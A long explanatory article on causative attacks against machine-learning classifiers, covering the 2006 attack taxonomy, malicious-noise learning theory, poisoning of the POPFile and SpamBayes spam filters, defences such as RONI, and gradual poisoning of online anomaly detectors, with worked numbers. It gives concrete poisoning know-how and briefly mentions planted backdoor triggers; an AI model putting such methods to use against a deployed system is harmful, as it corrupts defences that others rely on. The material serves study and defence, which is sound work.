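# Causative attacks on machine learning classifiers: poisoning the training data and altering the trained parameters

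## What a causative attack is and how it reaches a classifier

A causative attack on a machine learning classifier changes what the classifier has learned. The attacker can corrupt the examples used for training or alter the stored parameters that training produced. Either way, the classifier can then make mistakes on inputs that nobody has tampered with. In an exploratory attack, by contrast, the attacker probes an unchanged classifier for information or crafts inputs that it gets wrong. Much of the early research on causative attacks concerned security software such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, where the people with a motive to mislead the classifier also supply some of its training data.

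### Classifiers, training and retraining

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A network intrusion detection system, for example, takes an event on the network, described by a list of measurements (its features), and puts it in the class "normal" or the class "intrusion". In supervised learning no programmer writes the rule for doing this. A learning algorithm selects it from a family of candidate rules by means of a training set, which is a collection of examples that each carry the right class as a label. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the standard formula for a training set S of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ:

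f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here F is the family of candidate rules and ℓ is the loss, which is usually zero when the prediction f(xᵢ) agrees with the label yᵢ and larger when it does not. The sum is the training error, and the learner returns the rule f* that minimizes it. Many learners also add a penalty on complicated rules to avoid fitting chance patterns in one sample. Every example in S contributes a term to the sum, whoever supplied it, so an attacker who supplies examples can influence which rule the learner returns.

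Selecting a rule from the family means setting its parameters. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its parameters are one weight per feature and an offset. Versions with curved boundaries store a coefficient for each support vector, a training example that helps fix the boundary. A decision tree's parameters are the feature and cut-off value at each branching point and the class at each leaf. A neural network has a weight for each connection between units and usually a bias for each unit, so large networks have many millions of parameters.

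A small training error is useful only if it predicts a small error on new inputs. For this, most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the training data and later data come from the same distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that real data often violate this assumption, and that an attacker who controls some of the training data or new inputs can violate it deliberately. A causative attacker does this through the training data, and an exploratory attacker does it through the new inputs.

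Operators retrain most security classifiers from time to time, on some or all of the old and new data, because spam and network traffic change. Some classifiers, known as online learners, update continuously. This gives attackers repeated chances, and Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that a gradual causative attack on an online learner may be hard to detect. Few incidents are documented, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all three, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn from what they sent it.

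### The taxonomy of 2006

The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks comes from the 2006 paper by Barreno's group at the University of California, Berkeley, which sorted attacks along three axes.

Attacks on classifiers can be described along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training process "through influence over the training data", while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and relies on probing or offline analysis. The second is the security violation. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal traffic, which are false negatives, while an availability attack produces so many false negatives and false positives that the system is effectively unusable. The third is specificity, a continuum from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim at a very broad class of inputs, such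 as any false negative.

Four of the eight resulting classes are causative, and intrusion detection has an example of each. In a targeted integrity attack, the attacker has one particular exploit that the detector currently flags, and feeds the detector misleading traffic until it classifies that exploit as normal. In the indiscriminate version, any exploit that gets past the detector will do, so the attacker has more ways to succeed.

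A targeted availability attack makes the system unusable for one person or service. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes Chung and Mok's attack on Autograph, a system that learned rules for blocking computer worms. The attacking machine first scanned the network so that Autograph would classify it as infected. It then sent packets that imitated legitimate requests for a particular resource, and Autograph inferred a rule that blocked those requests. In an indiscriminate availability attack, the detector rejects all kinds of legitimate connections until the administrator disables it. This may have been the attacker's aim, since a disabled detector no longer stops intrusions.

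The distinction between integrity and availability attacks has shifted slightly over the years. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues tied availability mainly to false positives, meaning harmless input that the filter blocks. A year later Huang and colleagues went back to including both false positives and false negatives, and added privacy as a third violation, in which the attacker seeks confidential information from the learner. These definitions don't fit a classifier with ten classes of images well, because no class is the "intrusion" and a false positive has no fixed meaning. For classifiers in general, then, an availability attack causes so many errors that the classifier is no longer useful, and an integrity attack makes it misclassify chosen inputs while it still works on the rest.

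### How far the term extends

Read literally, the 2006 definition covers only causative attacks that work through the training data, and the 2010 and 2011 versions keep this condition. The later versions also describe an exploratory attacker as someone who does not influence the learned classifier. Neither term therefore covers someone who breaks into a server and overwrites the weights of a trained classifier, because that person influences the classifier without touching the training data.

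Some later writers use the term more broadly. In *Security Matters*, a survey of the field, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) count a "trojan" attack by Liu and colleagues as causative, although it leaves the original training process alone. The attacker retrains a finished model on extra data to produce a new model that responds to a planted trigger. The extension is modest because the attack still involves training data, although the data are the attacker's own. Researchers who study memory faults, in which an attacker inverts single bits of the stored weights, mostly use the name "bit-flip attack" and don't use the older taxonomy.

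The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses its own terms, which Vassilev and colleagues define in the March 2025 edition of its publication AI 100-2. NIST calls an attack at the training stage a "poisoning attack". In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. NIST calls an attack that modifies the inputs of a finished model "evasion", which corresponds to the exploratory integrity attack of 2006.

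NIST's vocabulary doesn't clearly classify tampering with the memory of a running classifier. One passage describes model poisoning as an attempt to modify the trained model directly, which would include such tampering, but the glossary limits poisoning to the training stage. The glossary mentions Rowhammer, a software technique that exploits disturbance errors in memory chips, only as a way to infer secrets, and NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity.

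From here on, "causative attack" has the wider sense, which covers both data poisoning and parameter attacks. Data poisoning means adding, removing, editing or relabelling training examples. A parameter attack means changing the stored numbers of an already trained model without touching its training data. There is a decent case for the narrow sense, which covers only data poisoning, because the two attacks require different access and different defences. Filtering suspicious training examples defends only against the first, and memory protection only against the second. But both attacks leave the victim with a changed classifier that errs on ordinary inputs, and the narrow sense leaves parameter attacks without a name.

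### Ways into the data and into the parameters

Attackers rarely have full access to a victim's computers, so they usually rely on openings that ordinary training practices create. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes three situations. In the first, the victim trains a model from scratch on data collected from outside sources, because gathering and labelling the data in-house would cost too much. In the second, the victim downloads a model trained by someone else and fine-tunes it on a smaller set of collected data, so both the model and the data may come from strangers. In the third, the victim hands all of the training to another company.

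That third situation gives the attacker the most control, but the victim can test the returned model on held-out data and will presumably reject it if its accuracy is poor. An availability attack is therefore of little use. A backdoor works much better because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger, so a test on ordinary inputs will not activate it.

An attacker who controls a training example does not always control its label. In malware detection, for instance, anyone may submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but the file's label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside process. Cinà and colleagues call an attack clean-label when the attacker slightly changes the features of training examples and leaves the labels alone. In a label flip, the attacker gives an example the wrong label without changing its features.

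Attackers can target the parameters instead of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and in the supply chain, where a supplier can tamper with a model before delivery. An attacker can also alter the parameters in the memory of the machine running the finished classifier, which requires neither access to the training data nor any part in the training.

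### One classifier attacked by both routes

A small nearest-mean classifier can show how the two routes differ. It averages the training examples in each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closer average. Suppose there is one feature, with negative examples at 1, 2 and 3 and positive examples at 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the threshold is halfway between them at 5, and the classifier gets all six examples right. The program stores only the threshold and which side of it is positive.

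| Case | Negative mean | Positive mean | Threshold | Errors on the six clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| One added point at 20, labelled negative | 6.5 | 8 | 7.25 | 1 |
| Two added points at 20, labelled negative | 9.2 | 8 | 8.6, with the sides reversed | 4 |
| Stored threshold overwritten with 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Adding one point at 20 with a negative label raises the negative mean from 2 to 6.5. The threshold moves to 7.25, so the positive example at 7 is misclassified. A second such point raises the negative mean above the positive mean. The classifier then labels everything below 8.6 as positive, so it gets 1, 2, 3 and 9 wrong and 7 and 8 right.

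The learner has worked correctly and found the best fit to the data it received. The training error that the classifier minimizes is the sum of squared distances from the examples in a class to a single value, and the mean is the value that makes this sum smallest. With the point at 20 among the negatives, a mean of 2 would give a sum of 326, while a mean of 6.5 gives 245.

The last row shows a parameter attack. The attacker leaves the training examples unchanged and replaces the stored threshold of 5 with 0. Every example then lies above the threshold, so the classifier labels the three negatives as positive.

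Retraining undoes the parameter attack, because the clean training set gives a threshold of 5 again. After the poisoning, retraining keeps giving 7.25, or 8.6 with the sides reversed, until the operator removes the added points. The operator can also check for tampering by recomputing the threshold from the stored data and comparing it with the one in use. This check detects a threshold that an attacker has overwritten with 0, but it misses poisoning because the two thresholds match.

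Retraining fully repairs a parameter attack only because the nearest-mean classifier starts afresh from its data. Fine-tuning a neural network starts from the existing weights, so some planted behaviour can survive it. After retraining, an attacker who still has access to the memory can overwrite the threshold again.

### What the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change

The damage in such an example depends on two assumptions that every study of causative attacks must make. One is how much the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues divide this knowledge into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data, and they advise designers to assume that the algorithm is public, as cryptographers do with ciphers. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and either the data or the parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker does not know these.

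White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they allow a worst-case analysis. In the nearest-mean example, an attacker who knows all six training points can calculate that adding one negative at position x moves the threshold to (38 + x)/8, as long as x is below 26. An error therefore appears once x rises above 18 or falls below −14. If x exceeds 26, the two means change places, and a single point at 30 causes the four errors that required two points at 20.

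An attacker without this knowledge can often collect similar data and train a surrogate model. The attacker then computes the attack against the surrogate and uses it on the real target. Cinà and colleagues classify such transfer attacks as "black-box", while Vassilev and colleagues call this partial knowledge "gray-box". A claim that an attack works in the black-box setting can therefore mean different things in different papers.

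The other assumption is the attack budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change. Huang and colleagues describe two ways of setting it for data. In the insertion model, the attacker controls a small number of examples and can make them anything. For example, a spammer writes whole messages but can get only a limited number into the training set. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but each only to a limited degree. This model suits a detector that measures traffic volumes, where the attacker can add traffic to a link but cannot remove what others send.

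Insertions are usually measured by the attacker's share of the training set. One added point among seven is about 14 per cent, and two among eight are 25 per cent. The share alone does not determine how many errors result. If every input had to lie between 0 and 10, one added negative could not cause any errors on the six clean examples, even though the share would still be 14 per cent.

Restrictions on labels matter as much. If an honest labeller had marked the point at 20 as positive, the threshold would have moved only to 6.5, causing no errors. A correctly labelled positive at 28 would move it to 7.5 and make the classifier misclassify the example at 7, so a clean-label attack is possible here, but the added point has to lie further out. Label flips are weaker still on these data. Flipping any one or two of the original six labels causes no errors, but flipping the labels of 1, 2 and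 9 swaps the positive and negative sides of the threshold, and the classifier gets all six examples wrong.

The budget for a parameter attack in memory is the number of bits the attacker can change, and it can be very small. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, replacing a stored 5 with 0 changes three bits.

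## Malicious noise and the first poisoned spam filters, 1993 to 2010

Theorists studied corrupted training data well before anyone classified attacks as causative or exploratory. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, now known as probably approximately correct learning, and a year later he extended it to examples containing errors of any kind. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how high the rate of such errors can be before every possible learning algorithm fails.

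### The malicious error model

In Kearns and Li's version of the model, the learner requests positive or negative examples one at a time. With probability 1 − β, it receives a correct example drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With probability β, an adversary supplies any input it chooses. The adversary can therefore pass off a negative example as a positive one, or supply an input that never occurs in ordinary data. It knows the true rule, the distributions and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power.

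The learner must return a rule with an error below e on clean positive examples and below e on clean negative ones. It must do this with any required probability short of certainty, for every possible true rule in the family and for all distributions. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can meet this standard when β is e/(1 + e) or more. For e = 5 per cent, this limit is about 4.8 per cent.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the learner. It uses two rules, A and B, and four inputs. Both rules label v positive and x negative. Rule A labels u positive and w negative, and rule B does the reverse. Almost any useful family of rules contains such a pair.

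Let e be 5 per cent and β be 1/21, which is exactly e/(1 + e). If A is the true rule, 95 per cent of the clean positives are v and 5 per cent are u, and 95 per cent of the clean negatives are x and 5 per cent are w. The adversary uses every error on a positive request to supply w, and every error on a negative request to supply u. If B is the true rule, u and w change places throughout. Out of every 21 examples of each class, the learner then receives on average:

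| True rule | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19 v, 1 u, 1 planted w | 19 x, 1 w, 1 planted u |
| B | 19 v, 1 w, 1 planted u | 19 x, 1 u, 1 planted w |

The learner cannot identify the examples the adversary planted, so the two rows are identical to it, and collecting more data doesn't help. If it labels u negative and A is true, it gets 5 per cent of the clean positives wrong. If it labels u positive and B is true, it gets 5 per cent of the clean negatives wrong. No learner can therefore succeed more than half the time in both situations. When β is higher than 1/21, the adversary can bring the effective rate down to 1/21 by supplying honest examples some of the time.

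Random errors do much less harm. Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, studied label errors that occur by chance at a fixed rate. For one family of logical formulas, they gave an efficient algorithm that finds the true rule at any error rate below one half. Chance errors affect all inputs equally, so most of the labels for each input are still correct. The malicious adversary puts every error on u and w, which are so rare that a few false examples can equal the true ones in number. Theorists still distinguish these two kinds of noise model, which *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls "benign" and "adversarial".

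Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can succeed below the limit if the family of rules is finite and β is less than e/4. It needs only to find any rule that disagrees with at most a fraction e/2 of a large enough sample. If e is 5 per cent, β must be below 1.25 per cent, so the true rule disagrees with at most about 1.25 per cent of the sample. A rule with an error of 5 per cent or more on one class disagrees with at least 3.75 per cent of the examples of that class, so a cut-off of 2.5 per cent separates the two. But finding a rule that meets the cut-off may take an impractical amount of computing time.

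Between these two rates, the amount of data matters. For a malicious rate that is Δ below e/(1 + e), *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* puts the number of examples needed at the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ, where d measures how flexible the family of rules is. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

A learner that uses examples of only one class tolerates far fewer errors. If each rule requires some combination of n yes-or-no features, a learner that sees only positive examples needs a malicious rate below e/(n − 1). For 101 features and e = 5 per cent, that limit is 0.05 per cent.

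Kearns and Li also describe a general way to make a learner more tolerant of malicious examples. They run it many times on fresh samples, expecting at least one sample to contain no malicious examples, and keep the rule that disagrees least with a further test sample. If the learner needs 1,000 examples per run and 0.5 per cent of examples are malicious, about one sample in 150 will contain none.

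The limit of e/(1 + e) applies to the best possible learner on the worst possible data, so it does not predict how a particular learner will perform. Some learners fail at much lower noise rates, and the nearest-mean classifier tolerates no malicious noise if inputs are unbounded. But a learner may perform well at noise rates above the limit if the classes lie far apart, or if the attacker cannot insert the examples that the proof requires. A spammer, for instance, can usually add only messages that will be labelled as spam.

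### Spam filters before 2008

A statistical spam filter splits each message into tokens, mostly words, and uses past mail to estimate how strongly each token indicates spam. Spammers responded by adding innocent words to their messages. In the early 2000s, people disagreed about whether this worked, and their opinions tended to follow their commercial interests. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, notes that companies selling other kinds of filter claimed that it worked, while a company selling a statistical filter claimed that it had little effect.

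In 2004, Graham-Cumming presented two experiments on a spam filter called POPFile. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. In the other, he used a hidden remote image to learn which messages had been delivered, and trained a second filter on this feedback. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through. Blocking remote images stops this attack.

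The words were also of little use against anyone else's filter. *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post from February 2004, notes that words such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott" were innocent in Graham-Cumming's mail but not in the writer's, and suggests that Graham-Cumming may once have attended a conference there.

Both of these attacks were exploratory. In the same year Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested a causative one. They added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter, and the filter began to associate those words with spam. Graham-Cumming reports that the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

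Graham-Cumming then tried to get more spam delivered by diluting the filter's statistics. Many filters estimate how typical a word is of spam by calculating the fraction of spam messages that contain it. He sent spam messages whose body was a single made-up eight-letter word. Each one increased the total number of spam messages without adding to the count of any real spam word, so the estimates for real words fell. The filter retrained itself on its own decisions, so nobody had to label the new messages. But it took 341,700 of these one-word messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognizing legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

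An easier attack appeared a few months later. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, exploited POPFile's counting of every repetition of a word. In one user's filter, the word "one" had a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam, so a single occurrence barely affected the classification. But 1,000 repetitions raise the ratio of the two probabilities, about 1.155, to the thousandth power, or about 10⁶², so a spam message with "one" added 1,000 times passed as legitimate.

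The causative part of the attack came when the user corrected the mistake, because reclassifying the message as spam added 1,000 to the spam count of "one". Guillion and Graham-Cumming demonstrated this by sending three spam messages stuffed with "thanks", "next" and "end", then reclassifying them as a user would. When a short legitimate message thanked the recipient for his mail, POPFile now marked it as spam. They had picked the three words to suit that message, although a spammer who sends hundreds of messages could choose them by chance. Capping the number of times a word counts in one message would defeat the attack.

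### SpamBayes and the contamination assumption

SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, does not count how many times a word appears in a message. *Exploiting machine learning to subvert your spam filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley, showed that an attacker could still make the filter useless by getting suitable messages into its training set.

They assumed that the attacker can send messages that the victim will use for training, which they called the contamination assumption. They imposed two restrictions. The attacker can write any message body but cannot choose the headers, and the victim always trains on the attack messages as spam. In their scenario, an organization retrains SpamBayes on everyone's mail, perhaps weekly. If it trains on everything it receives, the training set automatically includes the attack messages. If someone labels the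 training messages by hand, the attack messages are still included, correctly labelled as spam. Even if the organization trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

The attacker aims to make the filter reject legitimate mail, so these are causative availability attacks in the Berkeley taxonomy. A spammer gains if the victim loses patience and turns the filter off, and a company bidding for a contract gains if its competitors' bids end up in the spam folder.

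The score that SpamBayes gives each token depends only on how many messages contain it. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, sets out the calculation. If a word w appears in s of the S spam messages and in h of the H legitimate ones, its unsmoothed score is

P(w) = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H)

A score near 0 indicates legitimate mail and a score near 1 indicates spam. Take a word that appears in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in 1 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.0002/(0.0002 + 0.02), or about 0.01. Now let the victim train on 101 attack messages, all containing the word and all labelled as spam. The word is then in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, which is almost exactly 2 per cent, and its score rises to about 0.50. Rarer words change even more:

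| Legitimate messages with the word (of 5,000) | Score before the attack | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

SpamBayes smooths these scores by averaging each one with a prior belief, which has less weight the more training messages contain the word. To judge a new message, it takes up to 150 tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the smoothed scores of these n tokens by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

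I = (1 + U − V)/2, with U = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln P(w)) and V = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − P(w)))

F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If the tokens all point to legitimate mail, U is near 0 and V near 1, so the message score I is near 0. If they all point to spam, I is near 1. Strong evidence in both directions gives a score near 0.5. By default SpamBayes accepts a message that scores up to 0.15, marks it as spam above 0.9, and labels anything in between "unsure".

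In the example, the word that moved from 0.01 to 0.50 no longer counts as evidence, and the word that moved from 0.09 to 0.91 now counts as evidence of spam.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues derived both of their attacks from one optimization problem, in which the attacker chooses the words of the attack message to maximize the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. The attacker doesn't know exactly which message that will be, but has some idea of how likely each word is to appear in it.

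Adding a word to the attack message never lowers this expected score. Because the number of attack messages stays the same, the extra word changes only its own score, which rises if the training set has about as much spam as legitimate mail. The message score I never falls when the score of one of its words rises. The extra word therefore either raises the score of the next legitimate message or, if it does not appear there, has no effect.

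An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word in the attack messages. The dictionary attack approximates this by using a whole English dictionary. The focused attack is for an attacker who knows what a particular future message will contain. It needs only the words of that message, so its messages can be much shorter.

Nelson and colleagues ran their experiments on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages built around the mail of the energy company Enron. They drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the messages into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. They compared three dictionary attacks. One simulated the ideal attack with every possible word, one used the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary, and one used the 90,000 most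 common words in a sample of Usenet discussion groups.

With 101 attack messages, or 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate. The Usenet list did more damage than the Aspell dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Barreno found that neither the size of the training set nor the proportion of spam in it made much difference.

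The attack was larger than the figure of 1 per cent suggests, because the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole clean training set, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. The attacker had therefore supplied more than 85 per cent of the tokens. Messages this long should be easy to notice, but they did not test whether a user or a simple length check would remove them, and argued that an attacker could adapt to such checks.

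Even so, the amount of bad data does not fully explain the failure. The 101 messages were about 2 per cent of the spam in the training set. Kearns and Li's result implies that a learner can keep its error below 10 per cent on both classes at any malicious rate under 2.5 per cent, provided that it has enough data and some rule in its finite family classifies all clean mail correctly. Real mail may not satisfy the second condition. In any case, SpamBayes counts each word separately instead of looking for a rule that agrees with most of its training messages, so one long message can change tens of thousands of counts.

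For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues randomly chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and used a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. They simulated partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and 30 per cent of the words guessed, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets. The paper gives 300 messages as 16 per cent of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6 per cent.

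Guessing only some of the words is enough because including a word in the attack raises its spam score far more than omitting it lowers the score. A missed word's score falls slightly because more spam messages now lack it. In the earlier example, leaving the word out of the 101 attack messages would lower its score only from 0.0099 to 0.0097, whereas including it raises the score to 0.50.

The number of attack messages needed is less clear. Nelson and colleagues report that the filter misclassified 32 per cent of the targets when the attacker guessed half of the words and sent 100 attack messages. Barreno's thesis, from the same year, gives almost 100 per cent for what appears to be the same setting. Both figures support the conclusion that the attack works with incomplete knowledge, but neither is a reliable estimate of its strength.

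### Two early defences

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new message before training the filter on it. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the filter's existing mail. It trains the filter once with the new message and once without it, and counts how many more validation messages the filter gets wrong when it trains with the new message. It does this for five different draws and discards the message if the average increase in errors is large.

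In a small test, RONI caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam. The test covered 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between these values separates the two groups. The small training set helped RONI, since one dictionary message among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000.

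RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack raises the scores of words in one message that has not arrived yet. The validation set consists of older mail, which the filter classifies about as well as before unless some of it closely resembles the target. The defender would need to know which future message the attacker is targeting. The developer Justin Mason therefore suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that RONI be used only against the less targeted form of the attack (quoted in Van Gasse, 2008, *interesting paper*).

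The other defence, the dynamic threshold, leaves the attack messages in the training set and changes the cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise those of spam too. If all scores rose together, legitimate messages would still rank below spam, and new cut-offs could separate them. To find these cut-offs, the defender trains the filter on half of the training set and scores the other half. For each possible cut-off, the defender weighs the number of spam messages that score below it against the number of legitimate messages that score above it.

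In a preliminary experiment with dictionary attacks, this defence kept all legitimate mail out of the spam category and marked only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the inbox, so users would still have had to sort through the spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of words that are rare in legitimate mail more than those of common ones. A word found in 1,000 legitimate messages moves from 0.001 to 0.09, while a word found in 10 moves from 0.09 to 0.91. A legitimate message with many unusual words can therefore score higher than some spam, and no choice of cut-offs can then separate the two completely.

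## Classifiers that go on learning after deployment, from 2006

The dictionary attack made SpamBayes unusable in a single round of retraining. Many classifiers retrain repeatedly, and the current version often determines which new data the next version learns from. An attacker can move such a classifier in small steps, using data that the current version accepts at each step, until it reaches a state that no single batch of data would have produced.

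Researchers first worked out the mathematics of this for anomaly detectors. An anomaly detector learns only from normal data and flags inputs that differ too much from it, so it can catch intrusions that nobody has seen before. But normal traffic changes, so the detector has to keep learning from traffic that nobody has checked.

### Dragging a running mean

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that stores the mean of its training points and accepts a new point as normal if it lies within a fixed distance R of that mean. Every accepted point joins the training set, and the detector then recalculates the mean. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular intrusion that lies outside this radius. They assumed a very strong attacker, who knows the algorithm and the current mean, and that no honest points arrive once the attack has begun.

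A point beyond the radius has no effect, because the detector rejects it. The attacker therefore does best to place each point right at the edge, on the straight line from the current mean to the intrusion. If the detector holds k points with mean c, measured along that line, then

new mean = (k·c + (c + R)) / (k + 1) = c + R/(k + 1)

Each attack point moves the mean a little less than the one before, since it joins a larger set. Starting from n honest points, m attack points shift the mean by

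R × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)) ≈ R ln((n + m)/n)

A shift of D radii therefore takes about n(e^D − 1) attack points. For n = 100 and D = 5, that is about 14,700. The exact number is closer to 14,800 because the sum is slightly smaller than the logarithm. After this shift, the detector accepts an intrusion 6R from the original mean.

The number of points grows exponentially with the distance measured in radii. A smaller radius therefore protects the detector better, but it also makes the detector reject more legitimate traffic.

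In this calculation, the mean moves after every attack point. Many detectors retrain in batches instead, so all the points in a batch have to fit inside the same sphere. For a detector that starts with no honest data, Barreno and colleagues calculated that an attacker needs at least ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1) points to shift the mean by D radii in T rounds of retraining. A shift of five radii therefore takes at least 3,125 points in six rounds, 198 in ten or 89 in twenty. Five rounds are never enough, because every round after the first moves the mean by less than one radius. An operator who retrains rarely forces the attacker to send far more traffic or wait much longer.

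### What forgetting costs

A detector that keeps every point adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes in the traffic. After 15,000 points, such a change shifts the mean as slowly as an attack does. Operators therefore usually limit the detector's memory, so that each new point replaces an old one.

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) showed that a fixed-size memory removes the exponential protection. If the memory always holds n points and each attack point replaces a point at the current mean, each one shifts the mean by R/n, however many came before it. With a memory of 100 points, a shift of 5R takes 500 attack points.

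| Shift of the mean | Attack points needed if the detector keeps everything (n = 100) | Attack points needed with a memory of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18R | 20 | 18 |
| 1R | 172 | 100 |
| 2R | 639 | 200 |
| 3R | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5R | 14,741 | 500 |

Other ways of choosing which point to discard don't help the defender much. Replacing a random point gives the same result on average. Replacing the oldest point is somewhat worse at first, because the attacker's points displace legitimate ones that lie further back. After 100 attack points, the mean has moved about 1.7R instead of 1R.

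Kloft and Laskov also found an attack on the rule that replaces the stored point nearest to the new one. This rule looks more promising than the others because an attacker who keeps sending similar points would mostly overwrite its own. In their attack, the attacker calculates, for each stored point, how far forward a new point could lie while staying inside the radius and closer to that stored point than to any other. It then makes the replacement that gains the most. In simulations with 100 stored points, the mean again moved in proportion to the number of attack points. It moved slowly when each point had only two features, but with 100 features this rule was about as weak as the others.

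Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on real web traffic. The normal data were 2,950 requests to a server at a German research institute, and the intrusions were 69 exploits of 20 types from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences in it and held 250 requests in memory. The attacker always succeeded after replacing at most 35 per cent of the memory, or about 88 requests. The mean moved at only about half the theoretical speed, because the attacker has to send requests and most points in the feature space correspond to no valid string of bytes. They approximated the ideal points by joining pieces of normal requests, which made the attack requests long and so conspicuous.

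The exploits in these experiments lay close to the boundary. In a related measurement with 1,000 training requests, the typical exploit of each type was between 0.06R and 0.18R outside it. At such distances, keeping all the data raises the number of points the attacker needs only from 18 to 20 (first row of the table). The exponential guarantee of 2006 helps only against intrusions that look very unlike normal traffic.

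The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* extends this kind of calculation to detectors that don't use a single mean. It estimates the smallest number of poisoned points an attacker would need against three common methods. Two of them judge a point by how densely other points surround it, and the third is a support vector machine trained on one class.

### When honest traffic pulls back

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker supplies every new point. On a working network, legitimate traffic also arrives and pulls the mean back towards where it started. Kloft and Laskov worked out how far the attacker can still move the mean by supplying a fraction ν of the points used to update it.

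Suppose the mean is already D radii from its starting position. An attack point moves it forward by R/n. An honest point lies, on average, at the starting position, so it pulls the mean back by DR/n. The expected change per new point is

(R/n) × (ν − (1 − ν)D)

which is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). The mean therefore stops moving forward at that distance, apart from random fluctuations. This fraction is simply the number of attack points for each honest point. An attacker who sends one point for every four honest ones can move the mean by a quarter of a radius, and waiting longer doesn't get it any further. A shift of 5R would require five attack points for each honest one, or 83 per cent of the traffic.

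The attacker also needs time to get close to the limit. An attacker who supplies a fifth of the traffic to a classifier with a memory of 1,000 points has covered 55 per cent of the possible distance after 1,000 new points and 91 per cent after 3,000.

For the 20 types of exploit, the formula gives minimum shares between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack for one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2 per cent. The attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16.

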